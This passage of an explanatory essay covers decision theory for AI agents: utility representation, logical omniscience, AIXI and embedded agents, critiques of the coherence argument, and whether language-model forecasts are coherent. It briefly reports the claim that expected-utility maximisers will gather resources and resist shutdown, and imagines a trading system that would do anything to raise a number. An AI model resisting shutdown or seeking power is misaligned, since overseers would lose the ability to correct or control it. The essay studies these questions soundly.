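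In general, the preferences stay the same if we replace P(X) by P(X) · (c · Des(X) + d) and Des(X) by (a · Des(X) + b)/(c · Des(X) + d), as long as ad − bc is positive and the new probabilities are positive and sum to 1. In the example, a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1. The probability is unique only if desirabilities are unbounded both above and below. Savage's probability is unique even though his utilities are bounded, but he relies on impossible acts and assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

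### Preferences without complete worlds

The Jeffrey–Bolker theory also does not require a utility for each complete world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, its preferences come from a function that assigns a number to each configuration, and a computer could calculate that function to any precision.

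The last requirement rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 for pressing a button on any day, and −10 if it never presses it. We can write each world as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it finds a 1. But if it has found only zeros, a 1 may still be to come. The program therefore runs forever in a world where the agent never presses the button.

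In Demski's alternative, the agent evaluates events directly, without needing to evaluate complete worlds. Complete worlds need not even exist, since the agent may be able to describe any event in more detail. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, and so on. After k days without a press, the probability that it will ever press is 1/(1 + 2ᵏ), which is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one day and 1/5 after two. The expected utility of the future falls from 0 to about −3.3 and then to −6. The agent can calculate all this without inspecting an infinite string, and it will press the button at once because pressing is worth 10.

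Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have even an approximate utility function, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. The same distinction applies to learned agents. Many reinforcement learners estimate how much reward will follow from the present situation, and they can do so without scoring every possible future.

A review published alongside the essay accepts that an agent shouldn't need a theory of fundamental physics to have preferences. But it objects that Demski doesn't say what language the propositions belong to or how their desirabilities should change with evidence. It also questions whether we need utilities that no computer can calculate.

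Expectations about events can be just as hard to calculate. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can calculate the chance of a press on any given day, but no algorithm can calculate to arbitrary precision the chance that the button is ever pressed, because that would solve the halting problem. Preferences about such events may also rule out a best plan. If pressing on day n has utility 10 − 1/n, and never pressing is worse than pressing on any day, then pressing a day later is always better, so no plan is best.

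Demski himself prefers a further step to logical induction, a theory of beliefs that a reasoner improves as it calculates.

### What the agent hasn't worked out

A coherent probability function assigns 1 to every logical truth. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. An agent that is certain of some axioms must therefore also be certain of everything that follows from them, a property philosophers call *logical omniscience*.

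The definition of pi settles the digit in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰, so a coherent agent must give that digit probability 1 and the other nine 0, even though nobody knows the digit and it is natural to give each of the ten a probability of 1/10. In Savage's terms, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7 is the same act as either getting a dollar in every possible state or getting nothing in every possible state, so the agent must value it at exactly a dollar or nothing. If the digit is 3, an agent that pays 10 cents for the ticket loses whatever happens, although nobody could arrange this sure loss on purpose without knowing the digit.

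No bounded agent can meet this standard. Pi has infinitely many digits, so a finite memory can't hold them all. Calculating the digit in place 10¹⁰⁰ by any known method would take more steps than any physical computer could perform. Even a computer with unlimited speed could not meet the standard for logic in general, because no program can assign probability 1 to every provable statement of arithmetic and 0 to every refutable one.

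Assuming logical omniscience also makes it impossible to explain why anyone should calculate. Suppose you can win $1 by naming an unknown digit closer to the decimal point. A guess is worth 10 cents and the right answer is worth a dollar, so it makes sense to pay up to 90 cents for the calculation. A coherent agent would pay nothing, since it already knows the answer. Hájek quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who similarly argues that an agent that already knows every logical consequence has no need to deliberate.

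We could treat the calculation as an experiment and give each digit a 1/10 chance of appearing on the screen. This is a valid probability over what the screen will show, as long as the agent ignores what it knows about how the calculator works. But many different formulas define pi, and an agent that hasn't noticed that two of them are equivalent may give the same digit a different probability under each. To rule this out in every case, the agent would again have to know all of mathematics.

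Language models are not logically omniscient. A model that works through a problem before answering can go from a guess to near certainty without receiving new information from outside. Savage's agent revises its probabilities only when it observes something, so his theory cannot account for this change.

An agent's calculations are even harder to cover with one probability distribution when the agent can work out its own choice. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If the agent knows it will take the $10, then taking the $5 has probability zero, so calculating expected utility conditional on taking the $5 requires dividing by zero.

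An agent that reasons by proof can also go wrong. Suppose it looks for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. A proof would make the statement true, because the agent would then take the $5 and get $5. The claim about the $10 would be true simply because the agent doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, a statement is provable if we can prove that a proof of it would make it true. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

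A little uncertainty about one's own acts prevents the division by zero, but it doesn't make the resulting expectations sensible. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent believes that it would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore associates that path with being broken and always goes left, even though the right-hand path may be good. If the agent sometimes tries each act on purpose and meets similar situations often enough, it can learn what the acts lead to.

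### Agents that predict each other

AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, avoids self-prediction altogether. Let h be the history so far, a the agent's next act, and e the next *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI predicts percepts by averaging over environments ν:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a).

The weights w start higher for environments that a short program can describe, and Bayes' rule then updates them as percepts arrive. AIXI picks the acts with the highest expected total reward. It assigns a probability to each percept given its acts, but not to the acts themselves. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons.

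This separation becomes a problem when the game contains similar players. AIXI considers only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself cannot be approximated this way. Its hypotheses therefore exclude an environment that contains a second AIXI. In that environment, the usual guarantee that its predictions become accurate no longer applies, because the guarantee requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent gives the true environment positive weight from the start.

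Adding the missing hypotheses by hand doesn't help. If we add the second player's policy to the first player's hypotheses, the first player may change its own policy in response. We then have to add the new policy to the second player's hypotheses, which may change the second player's policy, and so on.

An agent can also set out to make any announced prediction of its act wrong, by learning the prediction and doing the opposite. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) considers the general claim that we can't always predict a free agent's act, even if we have full information and the agent doesn't choose at random.

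*Reflective oracles* avoid both problems in theory. They are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A program might query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, which makes the probability exactly one half. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can include worlds that contain other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent, but note that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

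The paper mainly studies a more direct change, *joint AIXI*, which uses one probability distribution for the whole sequence of acts and percepts. When joint AIXI considers an act, it conditions on that act, so hypotheses that made the act likely gain weight in its prediction of what follows.

Their negative result uses one of the simplest possible environments, in which each percept copies the act before it. For some sequences of acts, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. In the original AIXI's model, this probability stays above a fixed positive number for every sequence of acts.

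The positive result depends on rescaling the universal probability. Some of the programs behind it stop producing output, so the chances of the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the model learns any deterministic environment in its class, whatever acts are chosen, provided the interaction never ends. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether this extends to environments with randomness. The failure requires sequences of acts that no program can generate, and joint AIXI may never choose them. Whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice is an open question.

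### A model of oneself

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop the joint approach further. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* have beliefs about *universes*, each of which describes the agent together with its environment. Averaging over universes gives a single probability ρ, which is a product of two kinds of factor at every step:

ρ(a, e | h) = ρ(a | h) · ρ(e | h, a).

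The first factor is the *self-model*, which predicts the agent's next act. The second is the *environment model*, which predicts the percept that follows.

The agent finds the best response by replacing the self-model with a policy it can choose freely and looking for the policy with the highest expected reward under the environment model. The best response therefore doesn't depend on the self-model, much as an act's value under the Jeffrey–Bolker formula doesn't depend on how likely the act is. Every act must still have positive probability after every history, or the environment model would be undefined for some of the policies the agent has to compare.

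The joint model can still change what the agent does, because its acts are evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a similar agent. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. Within each universe, the two choices are independent.

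If the agent considers cooperating, the cooperative universe becomes 90% likely, and the chance that the other player cooperates is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. The expected reward from cooperating is 0.82 · 3 = 2.46. If the agent considers defecting, that chance drops to 0.18, and the expected reward is 0.18 · 5 + 0.82 · 1 = 1.72. So it cooperates. An agent that doesn't treat its own act as evidence gives the other player a 50% chance of cooperating either way. It expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects.

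Decision theorists call the first way of reasoning *evidential* and the second *causal*. The causal theorist objects that the agent can't affect the other player's choice, and does better by defecting whatever that choice is. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, and partly because today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

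They prove that if ρ gives enough weight to the true universe, its predictions of acts and percepts almost surely converge to the true probabilities. The self-model then converges to the policy the agent follows, even though the agent computes its best response without using the self-model. They also prove that several such agents interacting come close to an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs.

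The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's policy depends on its initial beliefs. Changing those beliefs changes the universe they have to include. To meet the condition, the researchers extend reflective oracles to embedded agents and construct an alternative, a predictor that can reason about programs that use the same predictor. The agents are idealised, so the construction doesn't show that a physical system could hold such a probability. The convergence theorem also covers only what happens under the actions the agent takes. The agent's expectations about actions it never tries can stay wrong, as they do for the agent that fears the right-hand path.

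Other versions of the agent do use the self-model. The simplest version plans only its next action and uses the self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. Because the history includes the improved choices it has already made, the self-model learns to predict further improvement. Under additional assumptions, this agent's behaviour converges to that of an agent that plans its whole future.

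Meulemans and colleagues suggest embedded Bayesian agents as a theoretical model of today's AI agents, whose networks also predict sequences of acts and observations. They add that developers usually treat the predictive network only as a starting point for reinforcement learning. After that training, the network's probability for an act is the σ factor of a strategy that reward has shaped. The system draws its acts from these probabilities, so their accuracy as forecasts of its next act is no evidence that it has a separate belief about what it will do.

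## Do agents that break the axioms lose out?

No physical agent can know every logical truth or compare every plan for its whole future, so none fully meets the expected-utility standard. Many AI safety researchers still expect capable systems to come close to it. They rely on the coherence argument, which holds that agents departing from the standard lose things they value and get nothing in return.

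The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in 2007, in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. He claimed that an agent without "vulnerabilities" must have preferences that fit a utility function and must choose by maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, made the case at length for general readers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), criticises the argument and sets it out like this:

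1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent such agents as maximising expected utility.

Here one strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Writers who use the argument usually add that expected utility maximisers will pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

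### Paying to go round in circles

Yudkowsky uses a money pump like the one with apples, oranges and pears. A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, and ends up a penny poorer.

Any consistent ranking of the toppings would prevent the loss, so the pump doesn't show which one the diner ought to like best. But the pump works only if the diner takes each offer without thinking about the next. Suppose the diner knows all three offers in advance, and the offers stop after a refusal. Reasoning backwards, the diner sees that accepting the onion would lead to mushroom. The diner prefers pineapple to mushroom, so the diner pays the penny for pineapple, refuses the onion, and loses nothing.

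To show a fault in an agent's preferences rather than a lack of foresight, a money pump must therefore work even when the agent knows which trades it will be offered. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives such arguments for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

An agent can also violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. It might prefer A to B and B to C, but be indifferent between A and C. A trader can still exploit it. The agent starts with C, pays a dollar for B and another dollar for A, then accepts one dollar to go back to C, which leaves it a dollar poorer than when it started.

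For the independence axiom, Yudkowsky uses a version of Allais's problem. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is equivalent to flipping a coin and getting nothing on heads or the first choice on tails.

Suppose a switch selects between the $1 million option and the $5 million option, and is currently set to $1 million. Before the coin flip, the agent pays a penny to move the switch, since it prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, the agent has a 90% chance of $5 million but would rather have $1 million for certain, so it pays another penny to move the switch back.

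Again, an agent can avoid the loss by planning. If it foresees that it will switch back, it can leave the switch alone, although it then keeps a prospect that it initially likes less. If it can stick to a plan, it can pay the first penny and refuse to pay the second. The pump works on agents that reconsider at every step and don't look ahead.

### What the cited theorems cover

Thornley's main objection is that no theorem establishes the first premise. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey and Bolker don't cover what happens to agents that break the axioms, and Savage's postulates even allow an agent to be indifferent between an act and another that dominates it. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, and an agent that meets those constraints can still have cyclic or incomplete preferences.

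The closest candidate is the statistician Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*, which Yudkowsky considers the real argument for expected utility. It covers policies for choosing actions in response to observations. In Thornley's summary, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible state of the world a positive probability.

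In the umbrella example, neither carrying the umbrella nor leaving it at home dominates the other, and each is best for some chance of rain. If the umbrella is torn and keeps off no rain, carrying it has utility −1 on a dry day and −5 on a wet one. Leaving it at home dominates carrying it, with utilities of 0 and −4, so carrying it is never the best choice, whatever the chance of rain.

The theorem derives probabilities from the absence of dominated policies. But it starts from numbers such as −1 and −4, which can represent an agent's preferences only if those preferences are already complete and transitive. The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose preferences aren't.

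Several commenters on Thornley's essay thought its title was too strong. They argued that these theorems are still about coherence, because they show what follows if an agent obeys certain principles. Doubting the assumptions of a theorem about voting systems, they said, is no reason to conclude that there are no such theorems. Thornley replied that people may use the label as they like, but that the first premise still has no proof. Yudkowsky's view on this point is similar, since he describes his own demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

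One commenter tried to supply the missing theorem by using money-pump arguments to establish transitivity and completeness, then applying the complete class theorem. The argument for completeness is the hardest step to defend.

### The money pump for completeness

An agent that must choose between two options can pick one without either preferring it or being indifferent between the two. Thornley tests for indifference by slightly improving one option. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes the agent prefer it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. This person has a *gap* in their preferences, which completeness forbids.

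Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a dollar taken away, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. If it is offered B in exchange, it may accept because it doesn't prefer A to B. If it is then offered A-minus for B, it may accept again and end up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

The agent's preferences allow this loss but don't require it. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents it. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down an option never chooses anything it likes less than that option. The agent gave up A, so it refuses A-minus and keeps B.

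The rule never makes the agent choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can look ahead. Such an agent gives up A only if it can reach an option that isn't worse than A. The rule forbids any option worse than A but still permits this one. The permitted option can't be worse than a forbidden one, because by transitivity it would then be worse than A.

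As first stated, the rule forbids some sensible trades under uncertainty. Suppose an agent turns down $10 in favour of a ticket with a good chance of winning $100, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers $9 for the worthless ticket. The rule forbids the trade because $9 is less than the $10 the agent turned down. Thornley accepted a similar objection and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant in the meantime.

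Gustafsson defends completeness with an argument meant to rule out such policies. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once A is gone, choosing between B and A-minus is the same as if A had never been available, so choosing A-minus is not irrational. But giving up A and ending with A-minus is irrational as a whole, and Gustafsson also assumes that every irrational series of choices contains at least one irrational choice. Giving up A must therefore have been irrational. From this he derives a general requirement to avoid such situations and uses it to build a second pump, in which the agent's preferences compel every losing step.

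Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether an agent's past may affect its present choice. Gustafsson assumes it may not, which has some appeal because an agent that cares only about outcomes has no obvious reason to care how it arrived at a choice. But his conclusion is about rationality, and a prediction about AI systems also requires that advanced agents will ignore the options they gave up. Thornley sees no reason to expect that of an agent that can protect itself by remembering those options.

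Many decision theorists never considered completeness a requirement of rationality. The economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) counts Aumann, Bewley, Mandler and even Savage as opponents of the requirement, although he kept the axiom in his own theory. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many in the field require only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that some complete and coherent ranking agrees with all the agent's preferences. The agent with the egg and the album meets this condition.

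### Can the gaps last?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the defence into proofs. He calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. He calls it *opportunistic*, a stricter condition, if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would allow that. An agent that trades only for options it strictly prefers would avoid the pump above, since it would never give up A for B. But if someone offered it B for A and then an improved A for B, it would refuse the first trade and miss the improvement.

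Petersen's rule makes the agent compare whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that no other such plan beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is opportunistic if its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The result also holds under uncertainty if the agent plans by working backwards from later choices. The proofs assume finitely many possible plans and precise probabilities. Petersen's agents thus keep the belief half of the Savage decomposition but have no single utility function.

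The rule may still end up filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. After turning down B in favour of A, the agent has to refuse anything worse than B, as if it now preferred A to all those options. Thornley concedes that a sufficiently varied history of choices would make the agent act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen. Petersen replies that what an agent picks shouldn't be confused with what its preferences permit. If a mule that can't compare hay with water walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its preferences also permitted it to walk towards the water. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, he proves that the rule fills none of the gaps when the set of options is fixed, and fills them only to a limited extent when new options appear.

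In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objected that this just moves all the completing of preferences to the moment when the agent picks its plan. The objection has some merit, because once the agent has a plan, it may behave like an agent with complete preferences. The difference still matters for prediction, because two identical agents could adopt different plans, and no single utility function would let us predict which plan each would choose.

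Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences does better by filling them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and must both agree to any exchange. John's utilities are 1 for anchovy, 2 for mushroom and 3 for pepperoni. David's are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If we treat the gaps as ties, no utility function fits these preferences, because mushroom and pepperoni would both have to equal anchovy, and therefore each other.

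Suppose the pair start with mushroom a quarter of the time and someone offers them anchovy, which John vetoes. The rest of the time they start with anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, which David vetoes. Before they know which case they are in, they can agree to give up some of their vetoes.

| | Both keep their vetoes | Both give them up | John gives his up, David gives his up with probability 1/3 |
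|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of mushroom | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of anchovy | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Chance of pepperoni | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| David's expected utility | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| John's expected utility | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If both give up their vetoes completely, David loses. The randomised contract in the last column makes both better off, because the chance of anchovy stays the same and pepperoni replaces mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps are unstable. An agent, or whoever designs it, has an incentive to keep filling them until the preferences fit a utility function.

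The argument depends on how the agent makes decisions. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley points out that the argument considers only agents that veto any trade one of their parts dislikes, without looking ahead. A pair that plans ahead can adopt the policy in the last column without a permanent contract. Each trade leaves one part worse off, but the pair has no preference against it. Wentworth and Lorell themselves list as difficulties that their agent ignores the future when it trades but considers it when it signs the contract, and that the two parts may have different beliefs about which offers will come. They suggest the foresight could come from a designer or the training process.

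However, if an agent can randomise, any plan that no other plan dominates maximises some weighted average of the utilities of the agent's parts. For example, the plan in the last column is among the best if David's utility counts twice as much as John's. So we can describe an agent that avoids dominated plans as maximising expected utility within one fixed problem. But the weights may differ in the next problem, and the agent's preferences don't determine them.

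Gaps in an agent's preferences also cause a problem that no money pump reveals. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) considers the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Suppose an agent scores options on speed and safety, and prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. A coin flip yields either 4 for speed and 0 for safety, or the reverse. The alternative is a certain 1 on both. If the agent compares gambles by their average scores, it prefers the flip, which averages 2 on each. But it prefers neither result of the flip to the certain option, so it violates the principle. The paper proves that with a sufficiently rich set of options, agents with gaps can't satisfy both this principle and the independence axiom.

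### Every policy maximises something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, grants that advanced agents will look like expected utility maximisers, but argues that we learn nothing about them from this. Any behaviour maximises the trivial utility function mentioned earlier, which assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. By that standard, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to have goals, and we can't exploit either, because they have nothing they want to keep.

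Thornley thinks some capable agents can't be represented as expected utility maximisers, while Shah thinks all agents can. Both can be right, because the answer depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function, so the coherence argument's conclusion doesn't help us predict what an agent will do. The conclusion does have content if outcomes are coarser, such as pizza toppings or money, but then we need evidence that the agent cares about those outcomes.

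Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence needn't rule out any behaviour to make some behaviour more likely. She adds that an agent may have real internal preferences that conflict, even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits what it does. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second couple is likely to drive off, once they settle the argument.

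In another of her examples, a digital assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the $5 one. If the assistant prefers more money and better memberships, it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. A competitor that doesn't waste the dollar has an advantage.

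Grace guesses that such changes mostly make agents more goal-directed. An assistant that values things inconsistently is more likely to settle on one exchange rate between them than to start valuing its exact history of purchases. But she doesn't know how strong this force is. After hundreds of thousands of years, humans still give inconsistent answers to Allais's problem. And if a system has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways, the argument may not apply to it directly.

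One could also rescue the argument by requiring the utility function to be simple, or to depend on the state of the world rather than on the agent's own acts. Shah agrees that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would probably be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. But these requirements are assumptions about how the agent works, and they don't follow from the fact that it avoids dominated strategies.

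A maximiser can be useful and highly capable even if its utility doesn't depend on the state of the whole world. For example, we could give a trading system a utility of 1 for doing what the most profitable trader would do when that is legal, and for making no trade when it isn't. The system would then maximise its utility by following a rule about its own actions. Chess programs play far better than any human while considering only legal moves. They never try to win by taking control of the opponent's computer, and this restriction doesn't expose them to a money pump within chess.

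Decision theory therefore doesn't prove that useful, powerful systems will be dangerous. The danger depends on practical matters, such as which agents are easier to train and which ones developers want to deploy. Some of these matters favour agents that pursue results, because it is easier to measure a trader's daily profit than to judge whether each trade was legal. Others favour agents with limits, because companies don't want to give control of their accounts to software that will do anything to increase a number. The case for limits may weaken as systems become more capable and are given broader tasks.

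### What training penalises

In Grace's account the agent has makers, and in Wentworth and Lorell's it has a designer. This suggests that training could push an agent towards coherence even if the agent never reflects on its own preferences. Suppose a shopping assistant has inconsistent rules that lose it a dollar whenever it meets a certain series of three offers. If one training episode in 100 contains that series, the fault lowers the average reward by a cent per episode, and training can correct it. If the series never occurs in training, the fault doesn't lower the reward, and the assistant may still have it when someone makes those offers after deployment.

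Training also penalises an agent only for losing reward, and that reward need not match what the agent values. If the assistant is rewarded for buying the right product regardless of price, it can waste money in every episode without penalty.

Consistency takes computation as well. Among 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs to compare and more than 166 million groups of three that could form a cycle, before counting gambles. Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. Correcting an inconsistency is worthwhile only if the losses it prevents outweigh the computation it takes, so a well-trained agent may keep many small inconsistencies. The rules that protect agents with incomplete preferences also require them to remember what they turned down and plan ahead.

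An agent can also easily become coherent by giving up on its original goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that an agent that insists on obeying the axioms may end up far from the best result by its original utility function. The twitching robot, for example, is perfectly coherent. Developers usually want good performance on a task, and an inconsistent agent that mostly succeeds can get more reward than a consistent one that doesn't.

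Some training data push towards complete preferences for reasons unrelated to money pumps. To align AI systems with human values, developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that these people generally have to pick one and can't say that the responses are incomparable. If they split evenly between A and B, and also between B and a slightly improved A, but always choose the improved A over the original, no model that gives each response one score and predicts choices from the difference between scores can fit all three results. The even splits require all three scores to be equal, but the last result requires the improved A to score higher than the original. The model has to treat part of the pattern as error, although people may find B incomparable to both versions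 of A. The scores are complete because any two numbers can be compared, but this doesn't show that the trained agent will act on equally complete preferences.

### The version that survives

The coherence argument supports the claim that, under certain conditions, agents face pressure to become more consistent. Suppose an agent has fairly stable preferences over outcomes that we can specify in advance, and often faces choices in which its inconsistencies make it miss the outcomes it prefers. If it would lose less by removing the inconsistencies than by keeping them, it has a reason to remove them, and a training process that penalises the same losses also favours removing them. The agent's behaviour in those choices should then come to resemble expected utility maximisation more closely.

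Yudkowsky's claim about highly capable systems fits this version. He argues that if we can't see a powerful machine wasting anything, we may as well treat it as coherent. This is a reason not to rely on the machine making mistakes we could spot, but we can't infer from it what the machine values or how it would resolve a trade-off it has never faced.

If the surviving argument is right, enough purchases of this kind in training will stop Grace's assistant from paying $6 for a $5 membership. But the argument gives no reason to expect the assistant to have an exact exchange rate between its user's health and its user's money, or to care about anything beyond the purchase.

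## Do a language model's forecasts come from one joint probability?

The coherence argument gives reasons to expect trained systems to be somewhat consistent, but no estimate of how consistent. Researchers can measure the consistency of a language model's probabilities by asking it to forecast related events and checking whether all its answers could come from one joint probability.

### Strings and events

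Every language model has one joint probability by construction, but it covers strings of tokens. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a string t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

The network supplies each factor on the right. At every step its probabilities for the next token sum to 1, so the products also sum to 1 over all strings of length n. Nobody could make a Dutch book against these probabilities by betting on which tokens come next. An untrained network with random weights is coherent in the same way, so this kind of coherence is not evidence that a model forecasts well.

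Suppose a model is certain to answer "0.6" when we ask for the probability that it will rain tomorrow, and certain to answer "0.5" when we ask for the probability that it will stay dry. These forecasts conflict because they add up to 1.1, but one joint distribution over strings can still produce both. The answers follow different questions, and the chain rule doesn't connect them. We could pick any answer for each of a million different questions, and some joint distribution over strings would produce them all.

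The network gave the string "0.6" a probability of 1, and the reader takes the string to mean a 60% chance of rain, so the 0.6 is also not one of the network's own probabilities. If the answers were probabilities of single events derived from one joint distribution over the weather (marginals), they would have to add up to 1. Training might make them do so, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

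### Is incoherence unavoidable?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues for the stronger claim that the architecture makes such conflicts inevitable. He assumes that an ideal model's token probabilities respect meaning. For example, "yes" should be as likely after "Is A true?" as "no" is after "Is A not true?". He then considers two statements, A and B, that can't both be true.

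| Question | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A true? | 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| Is B true? | 0.4 | 0.6 | no |
| Is A or B true? | 0.8 | 0.2 | yes |

Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a language model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked about A, 0.4 when asked about B and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". These token probabilities are coherent, but a system that always prints the most likely answer will answer no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B", which is inconsistent. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it will sometimes give different answers to the same question.

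The three answers can't all be true, but each is a sensible guess. If two horses each have a 40% chance of winning a race, the best guess about each is that it will lose, but the best guess overall is that one of the two will win. Goldstein grants that some philosophers consider such guesses rational, so he extends the argument to stated probabilities. Suppose the model's token probabilities are spread over three sets of forecasts, each coherent on its own.

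| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Forecast 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Forecast 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Likeliest answer** | | **30%** | **40%** | **30%** |
| **Weighted average** | | **21%** | **25%** | **46%** |

The model prints 30% for "A or B" because forecasts 2 and 3 both give that number and have a combined weight of 0.6. At these prices it would buy a $100 ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and sell a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person who was unsure which forecast to trust could avoid the loss by stating the weighted averages, which are coherent.

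One of the three replies Goldstein considers is to ask all the questions in a single conversation. The question about "A or B" then comes after the answers of 30% and 40%, and a model that knows the rules of probability can reply 70%. Goldstein accepts that the architecture does not prevent coherence in this case. He suggests that each conversation may create its own agent, which disappears when the conversation ends.

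Another reply is that a model may have coherent internal probabilities that its answers fail to express, such as the 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 in Goldstein's first table. Goldstein objects that such numbers aren't beliefs, because they produce outputs directly, without being combined with desires, and because the outputs are still incoherent. Even if they aren't beliefs, the network could still contain one joint probability. Whether a model's probabilities guide its choices is a separate question.

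The last reply is to weaken the assumptions about token probabilities. A model could ignore the logical links between questions where that makes its answers consistent. Or it could average the three forecasts before it answers and then put nearly all its probability on printing "21%". Goldstein thinks training works against both. Human texts contain varied claims about how likely things are, so a network that predicts those texts well should spread its probability over many numbers.

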